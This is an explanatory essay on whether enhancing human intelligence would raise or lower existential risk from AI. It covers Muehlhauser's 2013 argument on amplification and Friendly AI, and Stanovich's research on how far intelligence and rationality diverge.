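# Would Enhancing Human Cognition Raise or Lower Existential Risk? Intelligence, Rationality and the Outcome of AI

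## What do "smarter", "more rational" and "existential risk" mean here?

Cognitive enhancement is the improvement of people's mental capacities by schooling, drugs, genetic selection or other means. Researchers who study threats to humanity's survival disagree about whether it would reduce or increase those threats. Suppose a safe, cheap pill added 30 points to everyone's IQ. Scientists would solve problems they can't solve now. Solving some of them would help keep dangerous technology under control, but solving others would remove the only obstacles to building even more dangerous technology, including advanced artificial intelligence.

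An answer needs a clear idea of what the 30 points consist of, and of which danger they might affect.

### Existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Because the loss must be permanent, a nuclear war that killed most people but left survivors able to rebuild would fall outside the definition, even though it would be among the worst events in history. A stable world regime that permanently blocked further technological progress could fall inside it, even if nobody died. Besides extinction, Bostrom lists three kinds of existential catastrophe: humanity may stagnate forever, reach technological maturity in an irreparably bad form,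 or reach it in a good form and then ruin its prospects.

Humanity has survived asteroids and supervolcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, so Bostrom thinks it unlikely that a natural disaster will cause human extinction in the next hundred. Most of the risk comes from human activity, especially from technologies that people have yet to develop fully, such as advanced biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence. The abilities of the people who build and govern these technologies might therefore affect the risk. When Bostrom wrote, typical estimates of the total risk for this century ran from 10 to 20 percent, and he warned that they relied heavily on subjective judgement. Such estimates are too uncertain to show whether the pill had raised or lowered the total, so the argument has to rest on how smarter people would change what gets built, and in what order.

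### AGI, alignment, and research on capabilities and safety

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people can do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes this measurable by defining AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult across ten mental abilities, including reasoning, memory and speed. The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which also guides the design of most major IQ tests.

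Whether AGI already exists depends on the definition. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, declared that AGI was here, as did Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither statement came with a definition or a test. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, the science journalist George Musser reports that AGI was reached several years ago by some older definitions, while by others current systems still lack essential faculties. Musser also distinguishes generality from level of ability, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Worries about extinction mostly concern systems that are both general and well beyond human level.

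Alignment is the problem of making an AI reliably pursue what its makers, or humanity, intend. Texts from the 2010s use "Friendly AI" in much the same sense. The fear is that an AI far more capable than people, and pursuing something else, would take control of the future away from humans. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* ("HIA" stands for human intelligence amplification), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who researches ways to raise human intelligence, starts from the stark premise that if anyone builds genuine AGI before someone has solved alignment, everyone dies. Many AI researchers think the danger is much smaller. If they are right, the question about the pill still matters, but less is at stake.

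Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, while safety research makes them less likely to cause a catastrophe. Safety research includes alignment, as well as what *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) calls control (methods that constrain harmful behaviour) and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside opaque models). *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to relate the two kinds of research. In this model, the capability frontier is how powerful the best systems currently are, and the safety range is how powerful a system people could currently handle safely. Capabilities research advances the frontier and safety research extends the range. Danger begins when the frontier passes the range. Differential progress, in this model, means extending the range faster than the frontier advances.

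The boundary between the two kinds of work is less sharp than in the model. *Safetywashing* (2024) reports that many properties researchers measure as safety improve with general capability, so a developer can train a bigger model and advertise the result as safety progress. A smarter research community would therefore need to distinguish advances that extend the range from those that only move the frontier.

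### What an IQ score measures

An IQ score shows how a person did compared with others who took the same test. Psychologists scale the results so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is 15. Scores follow a bell curve fairly closely, so we can use the curve to estimate the share of people above any score. Scores of 130, 145 and 160 are two, three and four standard deviations above the average. The right-hand column below shows the effect of the pill, which moves the whole curve up by 30 points on today's scale.

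| Score | People at or above it today | People at or above it after the pill |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | about 1 in 44 | 1 in 2 |
| 145 | about 1 in 740 | about 1 in 6 |
| 160 | about 1 in 32,000 | about 1 in 44 |

The pill would make scores of 130 or higher about 22 times as common and scores of 160 or higher about 700 times as common. This would affect fields where progress depends on a few exceptional people far more than fields where it depends on money, labour or political agreement.

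Estimates of how many people have very high IQs, however, depend heavily on the assumed world average. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* put the number of people alive with an IQ above 145 at about 11 million, which is what a normal curve gives for a world average of 100. Another replied that test makers set the average using people in rich, healthy countries. Assuming a world average of 90 cuts the figure to about one million, and a rough country-by-country estimate gave 7.5 million. Tests are also hard to calibrate for very high scores, because a sample of a few thousand test-takers will usually include nobody at 160.

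IQ predicts a good deal about individual lives. According to the review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, scores at about age 11 correlate with national examination results at 16 at up to 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The review also reports moderate correlations with performance at work, somewhat higher in complex jobs. Der, Batty and Deary (2009), in *The association between IQ in adolescence and a range of health outcomes*, followed 7,476 Americans and found that those with higher scores in youth had better general health at 40 and lower depression scores. People with higher childhood scores also tend to live longer, and Iveson, Čukić and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligence and all-cause mortality in the 6-Day Sample*, note that allowing for the family's social position hardly seems to weaken the link.

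Some of this correlation is probably causal. *Multivariable two-sample Mendelian randomization estimates of the effects of intelligence and education* uses genetic variants associated with intelligence or schooling as a kind of natural experiment, since people do not choose their genes. Intelligence and schooling both appeared to improve most of the outcomes studied, and intelligence appeared to raise income even apart from its effect on schooling. The method can still mislead if the same variants affect health or income in other ways.

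These findings apply only partly to the pill. If everyone took it, everyone's health could improve, but they couldn't all get better jobs than their neighbours, because their ranking would stay the same. None of these studies measured how well a society handles a dangerous technology.

### Rationality

Intelligence and rationality are defined differently, though people often use "smart" to cover both. Epistemic rationality is forming beliefs that fit the evidence, and instrumental rationality is choosing actions that serve one's goals.

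Suppose a brilliant surgeon has put a large sum into a friend's company. The accounts get worse every quarter, and each time the surgeon finds an ingenious reason why they don't count. This is a failure of epistemic rationality, and the surgeon's cleverness makes it worse, because a slower thinker would have run out of excuses. Suppose also that a gifted mathematician wants above all to finish a doctorate, but spends each week on whichever puzzle is most entertaining. This is a failure of instrumental rationality, because the mathematician knows the thesis isn't getting written but still doesn't act to achieve the goal.

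Both people would do very well on an IQ test. The psychologist Keith Stanovich explains such cases by distinguishing the mind's processing capacity, which IQ tests measure, from the goals and habits of thought that determine how a person uses it. Benson-Tilsen, who advocates raising intelligence, concedes in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that very smart people can distort their own thinking until they believe false things.

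Rationality in either sense is also different from goodness. Someone who forms accurate beliefs and acts on them efficiently in order to do harm is rational by both definitions.

### Cognitive enhancement

The usual definition of cognitive enhancement, from Bostrom and Sandberg's *Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), is the amplification or extension of the mind's core capacities, such as attention, memory and reasoning, by improving the systems inside or outside the head that process information. Training that improves concentration in general counts, but memorising the capitals of Europe does not, because it only adds knowledge. Bostrom and Sandberg's main example is education, which people have practised for thousands of years. They also include meditation, caffeine and newer methods such as gene therapy and brain implants, most of which were experimental when they wrote. They take the newer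 methods seriously partly because a cheap pill might do more for its cost than years of extra schooling.

They distinguish enhancement from therapy, which repairs a specific defect, but admit that the line is often hard to draw. An enhanced person need not be outstanding. Someone who slightly improves a naturally poor memory may still remember less than a person with early Alzheimer's disease whose memory was once very good.

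Higher test scores do not always mean greater ability. Through much of the twentieth century, raw scores in most Western countries rose by about 2.5 IQ points per decade, a trend called the Flynn effect. At that rate, a population would gain the pill's 30 points in 120 years. Bostrom and Sandberg think the rise mostly reflects a change in which skills people develop, with little gain in the general ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The imaginary pill, by contrast, raises scores by raising that general ability.

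Human intelligence amplification is a narrower term for enhancement that aims at large gains in problem-solving ability. Benson-Tilsen has in mind gains of something like 30 or 50 IQ points in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a higher target of many people seven standard deviations above the average, or an IQ of 205. Only about one person in a trillion reaches that level on the bell curve, and far fewer than a trillion people have ever lived.

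Benson-Tilsen defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems where thinking is the bottleneck. This includes wisdom, good judgement and philosophical ability as well as mathematics and engineering, but not kindness or conscientiousness. In practice, the target is IQ, because it is fairly easy to measure and traits that are hard to measure are hard to increase. Benson-Tilsen calls this a cause for concern, since raising only the measurable traits could distort the result. The pill has the same limitation, because it is supposed to add 30 points of IQ but might not change the surgeon's excuses or the mathematician's puzzles.

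### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Is cognitive enhancement a good idea?" can mean at least three things.

The question can be whether enhancement is good for people. Much of the ethical literature addresses this, including Bostrom and Roache's *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* (2008). Evidence on health and income is relevant to it, as are worries about authenticity and the proper role of medicine.

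The question could also refer to total existential risk, from every source, or only to the chance that advanced AI leads to an existential catastrophe. Benson-Tilsen draws this distinction at the start of *HIA and X-risk part 1*, setting aside whether amplification is good for humanity in general and asking whether it increases or decreases existential risk from AGI. Benson-Tilsen answers that it probably decreases the risk, but is still unsure in *New cause area*, a March 2026 essay that urges more work on amplification.

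The debate over enhancement and catastrophe is about total risk and the outcome of AI. Someone can be certain that the pill would make lives longer and richer but have no idea whether it would make extinction more likely.

Total risk and AI risk can also move in opposite directions. Suppose the chance of existential catastrophe is 10 percent from AI and, independently, 5 percent from everything else. The chance of escaping both is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5 percent, so the total risk is 14.5 percent. Now suppose the pill helps researchers with alignment, which cuts the AI risk to 8 percent, but also helps people design pathogens, which raises the other risks to 9 percent. The chance of escaping both falls to 0.92 × 0.91, or about 83.7 percent, and the total risk rises to 16.3 percent. The larger AI's share of the total, the less likely other risks are to outweigh a change in AI risk, and people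 who think that AI dominates the total tend to treat the two questions as one.

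## What did Luke Muehlhauser argue?

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser published a short essay on intelligence amplification and Friendly AI. He was then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Muehlhauser was not sure that smarter people would be better at making AGI safe, a problem that looked extremely hard. He suspected that if people failed, it would be because they lacked rationality and philosophical skill, not IQ, and that a general rise in IQ might bring dangerous AI sooner.

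The essay relies on a psychological theory that he had summarised two years earlier, when he was more enthusiastic about enhancement.

### Capacity and reflectiveness

In *The Cognitive Science of Rationality* (2011), Muehlhauser set out Stanovich's theory, which divides the mind into three parts. The autonomous mind supplies fast, unconscious judgements, and people differ little in how it works. The algorithmic mind does slow, deliberate thinking. People differ a lot in how much of this they can manage, because they differ in working memory, mental speed and the other capacities that IQ tests measure. The reflective mind consists of a person's thinking dispositions, such as the habit of looking for alternative explanations.

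Muehlhauser gives the example of John, who tests positive for an extremely rare and fatal disease on a test that is right 80 percent of the time. John pays for an expensive treatment, empties his retirement fund, and then learns that he never had the disease. If the test is equally reliable for sick and healthy people, a sick person is four times as likely to test positive as a healthy one (80 percent against 20), so a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by four. For a disease that affects one person in ten million, John's chance of having it after the positive result was only about four in ten million.

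John needed three things to avoid this mistake. He had to know the rule for combining a test result with the rarity of a disease, an example of what Stanovich calls "mindware", or learned tools for thinking. He had to notice that his alarm was a poor guide and that the rule applied. And he had to keep the numbers in his head long enough to finish the calculation. On Stanovich's theory, the capacity IQ tests measure helps mainly with the calculation. A brilliant patient who had never learned the rule, or didn't think to use it, would have lost the money too.

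In March 2021 Muehlhauser added a note to this post warning that some of the studies he had cited might be unsound, because psychologists had by then failed to reproduce the results of many well-known experiments. He still believed that human reasoning is flawed and that people can improve it. The note does not mention amplification.

Muehlhauser applied the theory to enhancement in *Rationality Drugs*, also from 2011. He wrote that no pill can teach probability theory, but that a drug might still make people more rational. It could raise their cognitive capacity, so that they could carry out difficult reasoning, or their reflectiveness, so that they would choose to reason carefully more often.

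Muehlhauser found many substances that might increase capacity. Studies had linked modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, to better working memory, spatial planning and reaction time. Creatine and sugar seemed to help too. Some drugs that act on the brain's dopamine system improved working memory, though perhaps only in people whose memory was poor to begin with, and results for methylphenidate (Ritalin) were mixed. He knew of no drug that improved reflectiveness, and he had seen no experiment that gave people a drug and then measured their performance on a standard test of rationality. His conclusion that cognition-enhancing drugs should help therefore came from the theory, and he added that proven training methods could probably do more than any existing drug.

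A reader who had taken modafinil for one day replied that they had felt alert, happy and much more productive, but no more intelligent, since some of that day's work turned out to be poor. One person's day is very weak evidence, but it illustrates how a drug could increase output without improving judgement.

Muehlhauser still ended the post in favour of enhancement, because he thought people should make things better when they can. By 2013 he was asking a narrower question about the outcome of AI, and was much less confident.

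### Five considerations about Friendly AI

Muehlhauser began his 2013 essay by assuming that within the next couple of centuries the world would probably settle into one of four stable states: Friendly AI, unfriendly AI, extinction from some other cause, or a global government strong enough to stop anyone from building AGI. He wanted Friendly AI and asked what people could do to make it more likely. Amplification was one option. Others included working on the technical problems directly, studying strategy, improving political and scientific institutions, and copying human brains into computers before anyone built AGI. To be worth pursuing, amplification had to be better than these alternatives as well as better than doing nothing.

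Muehlhauser gave five considerations, which he described as quickly sketched. He noted that colleagues at MIRI, including its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, disagreed with some of his views on them.

The case for amplifying human intelligence starts from the possibility that Friendly AI is too hard for people as they are. It might take a large team with IQs above 200, while researchers with IQs of 130 to 170 could build unfriendly AI through trial and error, given a few more decades and a lot of computing power. Humanity would then have no chance unless it first raised intelligence or copied brains. Muehlhauser doubted that Friendly AI was this hard. He thought people with IQs of 130 to 170 could work it out in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right problems and were not racing against the builders of unfriendly AI, which he considered strictly easier to build. If they still failed, he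 would blame a lack of rationality and philosophical skill before a lack of IQ.

The figure of 50 to 150 years is Muehlhauser's estimate of how long the work would take if nobody were competing, not a forecast, and he gave no calculation for it. One commenter, who thought AGI was about a decade away if someone funded it properly, argued that on Muehlhauser's own figures the theory of Friendly AI would arrive far too late, so MIRI should take amplification more seriously. Thirteen years later, company leaders are declaring that AGI is here, and the condition that nobody is racing looks like the weakest part of the estimate.

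Amplification would be more attractive if Friendly AI researchers could keep it to themselves, because they would then gain on everyone else. Muehlhauser thought this would be very difficult. He could imagine one exception, a powerful technique with a risk, such as a 10 percent chance of cancer, that a few devoted researchers might accept but most of the AI field would refuse. A commenter proposed that MIRI pay for its employees to use genetic selection as soon as it became available and hope that the children grew up to care about Friendly AI. That would be legal and open, but it would take a generation to produce any researchers.

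If the technology can't be kept exclusive, it will probably spread and speed up economic growth and scientific progress. Whether that is good depends on whether faster growth makes Friendly AI more or less likely. Muehlhauser treated this as one of the two most important considerations and leaned, "sadly", towards the view that slower growth gives better chances. He admitted that he had not fully absorbed this view, since he had recently felt glee at economic news that, by his own reasoning, was bad for humanity's prospects. Economists and AI researchers still argue about the effect of growth on risk.

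The other was whether amplification would make people wiser as well as cleverer. If it raised rationality and philosophical ability, more people would recognise the danger of AGI and act sensibly. Muehlhauser put both terms in scare quotes because nobody knew how to measure them well, and he was not confident that either keeps improving predictably above an IQ of about 140. As evidence that they might, he believed that atheism, which he counted as a philosophical success, becomes more common above that level. As evidence against, he cited Stanovich's research and very intelligent people he knew who would be happy to see an AI maximise Kolmogorov complexity. This is the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces something, and it is highest for random noise, so an AI with that goal might fill the universe with noise.

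The remaining consideration, suggested by the researcher Carl Shulman, was that smarter designers might rely more on understanding, and less on powerful hardware and accumulated know-how, when they build AI. This would presumably make the AI safer, since people who understand why a system works have a better chance of controlling it. Muehlhauser thought Shulman was right but doubted that the effect was large enough to change the outcome.

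### The argument step by step

Muehlhauser stopped without drawing a formal conclusion and invited discussion. His reasoning can nevertheless be set out as six premises.

1. Unfriendly AI is easier to build than Friendly AI.
2. People with IQs of 130 to 170 are clever enough to work out Friendly AI, if they work on the right problems for long enough and without a race.
3. If they fail even so, the reason will probably be a lack of rationality and philosophical skill.
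4. Rationality and philosophical skill may not rise predictably with IQ above about 140.
5. Powerful amplification technology would spread widely and speed up economic growth and science in general.
6. Faster growth makes Friendly AI less likely.

Conclusion: amplification that raises IQ alone would supply little of what Friendly AI research lacks, and might make unfriendly AI more likely.

Muehlhauser was unsure that rationality keeps rising with intelligence above an IQ of 140. Psychologists could test whether it does. His premise is much weaker than a belief that rationality stops rising there, so his conclusion is also tentative.

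Two of Muehlhauser's premises are about AI. He stated flatly that one kind of AI is harder than the other, and gave it as his opinion that people with IQs of 130 to 170 could manage the harder kind. His claim about what would cause failure is about both AI and people, because it depends on what the work demands and what clever people tend to lack. He also thought the technology was likely to spread, which is a prediction about society. Much of his argument depends on the effect of growth, which he called a dominant consideration along with the worry about philosophical skill, but he held this premise loosely, and it is the only one on which he said he "leaned".

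Muehlhauser's pessimism about amplification is strongest if both of his premises are true, that rationality does not rise with IQ and that faster growth is harmful. If only the first is true, amplification would be disappointing but not dangerous. If only the second is true, amplification would do harm but also bring a large benefit, and someone would have to weigh one against the other.

Another argument that amplification could do harm requires no premise about the economy. In a hypothetical race, a careful team would finish Friendly AI in 50 years and a careless team would finish unfriendly AI in 60. Amplification then doubles the speed of any work that depends on IQ. The careless team's work depends only on IQ, so it now takes 30 years. Half of the careful team's work also depends on IQ and shrinks from 25 years to 12.5, but the other half depends on philosophical skill and still takes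 25, so the team needs 37.5 years and loses. If amplification had doubled philosophical skill as well, the careful team would have finished in 25 years and won. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it matters so much whether the two traits rise together.

### What his readers objected to

One commenter could not find the claim about atheism and IQ in the article Muehlhauser had linked. The article reported that the most eminent scientists are even less religious than other scientists. Muehlhauser agreed, and said he had other reasons to think that eminent scientists have higher IQs on average, many of them above 140. The commenter asked him to correct the post. Muehlhauser replied that it was a quick analysis, that tracking down all his evidence would take many hours, and that giving some of it was better than giving none.

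That is a fair account of how he came to write it, but the claim still has no direct source. Eminent scientists differ from other scientists in age, field, ambition, social circle and perhaps IQ, and any of these might affect religious belief. The correction doesn't damage his conclusion, however, because the figures on atheism were his evidence that philosophical skill keeps rising with IQ, and the case for amplification is weaker without them.

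A more serious objection was that intelligence might make rationality easier to teach. A commenter imagined a pill that adds 50 IQ points and agreed that handing it out would not by itself make the world more rational. But if the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning, developed a good curriculum, people who had taken the pill would learn more from it. The commenter also imagined a virus that cut everyone's IQ to 80. It might eliminate a few kinds of irrationality, but it would make any attempt to teach rationality or build Friendly AI hopeless.

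If this is right, the pill and the training work best together, and whether the pill by itself makes people rational is the wrong question. Muehlhauser's view of training was compatible with this. He wondered whether anyone could train people to be more rational and philosophically skilled than someone who already outdoes 95 percent of participants in Less Wrong, the web forum where he published the essay. He said the Center planned to find out but would have to grow a great deal first. The objection therefore helps the case for amplification only if someone develops the curriculum in time, because a pill without a curriculum would not resolve Muehlhauser's worry.

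Muehlhauser had asked whether people of normal high intelligence could work out Friendly AI at all. Another commenter thought it mattered more how often a team that believed it had succeeded would be right. A group with IQs around 150 might produce a design that looked safe but contained a fatal oversight, and it might get only one attempt. A group with IQs above 200 would presumably miss fewer details and have a better chance of noticing a problem in time.

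This seems to merit more attention than Muehlhauser's estimate gives it, since a 50-to-150-year project that ends in an undetected error is a catastrophe. But the psychological premise matters here too. More IQ should help people catch errors they overlook because the problem is too complicated for them. People also overlook errors because they want the design to work and stop checking, and Stanovich's theory gives no reason to expect more IQ to fix that.

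### The research proposal

Muehlhauser later tried to make the psychological premise testable. In *Project guide*, House and Muehlhauser suggest how to find out whether IQ predicts "metacognition" and "philosophical success", especially among people with extremely high scores. Metacognition usually means thinking about one's own thinking, and here it stands for the reflective mind. The guide is undated but links to a blog post from June 2014. *SRG 4*, an October 2014 session of an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, links to a project guide beside the question of how IQ relates to philosophical ability, reflectiveness and the avoidance of catastrophic errors.

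House and Muehlhauser state the worry slightly differently than the 2013 essay does. They consider a powerful kind of enhancement, such as iterated embryo selection, which would run many rounds of genetic selection within one human generation. If it raised IQ without raising metacognition and philosophical success, it might speed up progress towards AGI more than progress towards Friendly AI. This version leaves out economic growth and, like the example of the two teams, depends on which kind of research would gain more.

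The first half of the project is a laboratory study. A researcher would read Stanovich's *Rationality and the Reflective Mind*, pick some reasoning tests on which his theory predicts that a high IQ will help and others on which it predicts that it won't, and ask Stanovich which of them he had not yet tried. Volunteers would then take both kinds. The worry would remain if people with very high IQs did well only on the tests where the theory predicts they will, and would ease if they also did well on the others, which test reflectiveness.

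The second half is a survey in which researchers would decide which philosophical positions are correct and see whether people with higher IQs are more likely to hold them. House and Muehlhauser think the question matters because Friendly AI seems to require more philosophical success than problems such as nuclear security or climate change. They suggest atheism, followed by a question mark, as an example of a correct position, and note that 72.8 percent of respondents accept it in a survey of 3,226 philosophers. They list two surveys as models, one of eminent scientists' belief in God and one of belief in the paranormal among members of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs.

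The laboratory study is the sounder of the two parts. Researchers who must assume the right answers in advance will mostly learn whether clever people agree with them, and more than a quarter of the philosophers did not accept even the guide's own example. Agreement on God would also be weak evidence of whether someone can solve an unfamiliar philosophical problem, which Friendly AI would require.

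Both halves have two further problems. Very high scores are rare, so it would be hard to recruit enough people at the level that matters most. And even a strong correlation between IQ and reflectiveness would not show that raising someone's IQ makes them more reflective, because a good education or a curious temperament might produce both. House and Muehlhauser say the worry would ease somewhat if amplifying IQ "predictably amplifies" the other traits, but a study that raises nobody's IQ can provide only indirect evidence that it does.

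### Baron's harmless pill

House and Muehlhauser cite Stanovich as someone who shares the worry, referring to comments that Muehlhauser had posted on his own blog under the title *Stanovich on Intelligence Enhancement*. In his published work, Stanovich makes a prediction on the same subject, using a thought experiment he credits to the psychologist Jonathan Baron.

In Stanovich's version of the thought experiment, in *How to Think Rationally about World Problems* (2018), everyone in North America takes a harmless pill at bedtime and wakes up able to hold one more item in working memory. Stanovich, like Baron, thinks very little would change the next day. People would still use ineffective medical treatments, make poor financial decisions and misjudge risks, but they would do so faster. A pill that improved how people form beliefs, check them for consistency and control their behaviour might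 make their lives much better.

Stanovich had drawn the same contrast in 2009, in the last chapter of *What Intelligence Tests Miss*. According to Kaj Sotala's summary of the book, Stanovich argued that raising average intelligence would have little or no effect on general well-being, while teaching people to be more rational would bring large social benefits. Scattered Thoughts' *Notes on What Intelligence Tests Miss* (2016) countered this argument with *Hive Mind*, in which the economist Garett Jones argues that a nation's average IQ matters a great deal to its prosperity.

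The thought experiment is persuasive partly because it assumes that the pill leaves people's habits and dispositions unchanged, which is the point in dispute between Muehlhauser and those who hope that amplification would make people wiser. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne et al., 2021) found a correlation of 0.54 between the two traits among 331 people. That is low enough that many clever people could still be irrational, but it doesn't show what the pill would do.

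The story also ends after a day, before anyone has time to learn statistics, change careers or notice a bad habit, so it isn't evidence against the commenter's claim that cleverer people would get more out of training. Greater intelligence may have different effects over decades. Stanovich himself notes that violence, hunger and poverty declined over the period of the Flynn effect, and he allows that rising intelligence may have contributed, along with rising rationality.

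The argument also assumes that what holds for its medical and financial examples holds for alignment. Doctors already know which treatments work, and financial advisers know which investments are foolish, so a patient or an investor can do better without solving anything new. Extra mental capacity is least useful in such cases and should matter more in a field like alignment, where nobody knows the answer. One additional slot in working memory is also a modest gain compared with the 30 or 50 IQ points that advocates of amplification have in mind.

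On the other hand, the thought experiment may understate the danger. Baron and Stanovich are concerned with whether people would be happier, and a pill that helps people make the same mistakes faster would mostly fail to achieve that. But if the mistake is building a powerful AI before anyone can control it, making that mistake sooner leaves people less time to avoid it.

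## How far do intelligence and rationality come apart?

Muehlhauser's worry applies only if rationality lags behind IQ. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested people for both traits and reported correlations from about zero to about 0.7. Much of that range comes from differences in how they measured rationality. Stanovich has published figures near both ends, and his model helps explain why they differ.

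### One problem worked through the model

A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people immediately think of ten cents. If the ball cost ten cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair would cost $1.20.

In Stanovich's model, the answer "ten cents" comes from the autonomous mind. Evans and Stanovich (2013) treat such fast answers as defaults that stand unless slower reasoning intervenes. A person first has to suspect that the easy answer might be wrong and think it worth checking, which depends on the reflective mind.

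The person then has to hold back "ten cents" while trying out other prices. Stanovich calls this cognitive decoupling, because the thinker must keep an imagined situation separate from what seems to be true. Starting to decouple depends on disposition, but sustaining it takes capacity, which belongs to the algorithmic mind. Finally, the person needs mindware to produce a better answer, here a little algebra or the habit of checking a sum.

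Nearly any adult who starts to check the answer can do the arithmetic. Yet Shane Frederick, whose test made the problem famous, found that large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard answered ten cents, a result Stanovich and West cite in their 2014 article *What Intelligence Tests Miss*. These students had more than enough capacity to solve the problem, so under the model their mistake was a failure of the reflective mind.

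Stanovich calls this kind of error miserly processing, in which people save effort by accepting the first answer that comes to mind. Other errors occur because people lack knowledge, such as the rule John needed to interpret his medical test. People also make errors because they have learned false beliefs, which Stanovich calls contaminated mindware. For example, a gambler may calculate the stakes carefully but still lose money because he believes that a number is "due".

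IQ should help with some of these errors more than others, but the model does not imply that intelligence and rationality are unrelated. Scattered Thoughts' *Notes on the rationality quotient toward a test of rational thinking* (2017) points out that any broad test of rationality will correlate strongly with IQ, because sustained decoupling depends on IQ and clever people probably pick up useful mindware more easily.

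Clever people may also need to correct themselves less often. Burgoyne et al. cite a 2018 experiment by Valerie Thompson and colleagues, in which people who scored higher on an intelligence test were more likely to get reasoning problems right with their first, intuitive answer. They may have practised the correct method until it became automatic. If so, intelligence can improve the autonomous mind over time, which is missing from a simple account of fast errors and slow corrections.

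### Best performance and typical behaviour

An IQ test measures what people can do when they know what the task is and are trying hard. Rationality also depends on what they do when nobody has told them that a problem calls for careful thought.

*Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) illustrates the difference with a well-known puzzle about a woman called Linda, who cares deeply about discrimination and social justice. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. But the description makes the second option tempting, and the instructions don't warn people to ignore the description. IQ questions contain no such lure, and their instructions try to make the task unambiguous.

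The Linda puzzle is meant to test whether people apply a rule of probability without being prompted. Someone who can define a control group in an exam may still read about a miracle diet without asking what happened to the people who didn't try it.

Rationality tests only partly measure how people reason in everyday life. Scattered Thoughts notes that anyone with relevant training can usually tell what a test question is about, and that using a formula on an obvious test question does not show that a person would think of it in daily life. To the extent that this is right, rationality tests also measure best performance, and their scores will correlate more strongly with IQ than everyday rationality does.

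### What a correlation of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 means

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one trait that goes along with variation in the other. That share is 9 percent for a correlation of 0.3, 25 percent for 0.5 and 49 percent for 0.7. The table shows the chance that a clever person is a poor reasoner at each of these correlations. Its figures hold if both traits follow a bell curve and the relation between them is the same at every level of IQ.

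| Correlation | People in the top half for IQ who are in the bottom half for rationality | People with an IQ of 130 who are below average for rationality | People with an IQ of 130 who are in the top 2.3 percent for rationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 2% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 26% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 12% | 12% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 2.5% | 20% |

An IQ of 130 is in the top 2.3 percent. If the correlation between intelligence and rationality is 0.3, about a quarter of people with that score are less rational than average. At 0.7, only one in forty is. But even at 0.7, four out of five people with an IQ of 130 are less exceptional in rationality than in intelligence. A field that needs people who are outstanding in both will find few of them at either correlation.

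### Which biases shrink with ability?

The best-known evidence that intelligence and rationality are partly independent comes from Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*. In seven studies, they found many biases that were unrelated to cognitive ability, including the error in the Linda puzzle, anchoring (being swayed by an irrelevant number), framing (choosing differently when the same facts are worded differently) and the sunk-cost effect (persisting with something because of what one has already spent on it).

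In a further experiment, Stanovich and West found four biases that more able people did tend to avoid:

- **Denominator neglect.** People prefer a bowl with 8 winning tickets in 100 to a bowl with 1 in 10, although the second gives the better chance.
- **Probability matching.** If a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, always betting on heads wins 70 percent of bets. Many people bet on heads only 70 percent of the time, which wins just 58 percent.
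- **Belief bias.** People accept a bad argument because its conclusion is true, such as "living things need water, roses need water, so roses are living things".
- **Matching bias.** Asked which cards to turn over to test the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is an even number on the other", people choose the cards the rule mentions, an A and a 4. They should choose the A and the 7, because an A behind the 7 would break the rule.

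The two groups of biases differ partly in how researchers measured them. In their 2014 article, Stanovich and West write that several classic biases are largely independent of intelligence "if run in between-subjects designs", where each person sees only one version of a problem. To study framing, a researcher might tell some people that 90 percent of patients survive an operation and others that 10 percent die, then check whether the wording makes less difference among the more intelligent participants. If everyone sees both versions, an intelligent participant can notice that they describe the same odds and answer consistently.

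Results on the Linda puzzle can depend heavily on the study's design. The 2008 studies found the bias unrelated to ability. But when Burgoyne and colleagues asked each participant to choose between the two statements in seven problems of this type, scores correlated moderately (0.39) with Raven's matrices, a standard test of reasoning with patterns.

A natural explanation is that intelligence helps people follow a rule once they notice that it applies, but doesn't help them much to notice. If so, a higher IQ might not improve judgement much outside the laboratory, where people seldom see the same choice worded in two ways. The explanation is uncertain, however, because showing people both versions has not always reduced their biases, and even then they may not realise what the researcher is testing (Berthet and de Gardelle, 2023, *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*).

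### The bias blind spot

People tend to think they are less biased than others, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich asked whether it was smaller in people with greater "cognitive sophistication". As *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) recounts, they used four measures: participants' self-reported scores on the SAT (an American university entrance exam), a set of trick questions like the bat and ball, and questionnaires on enjoyment of thinking and on open-mindedness. All four correlated positively with the size of the blind spot.

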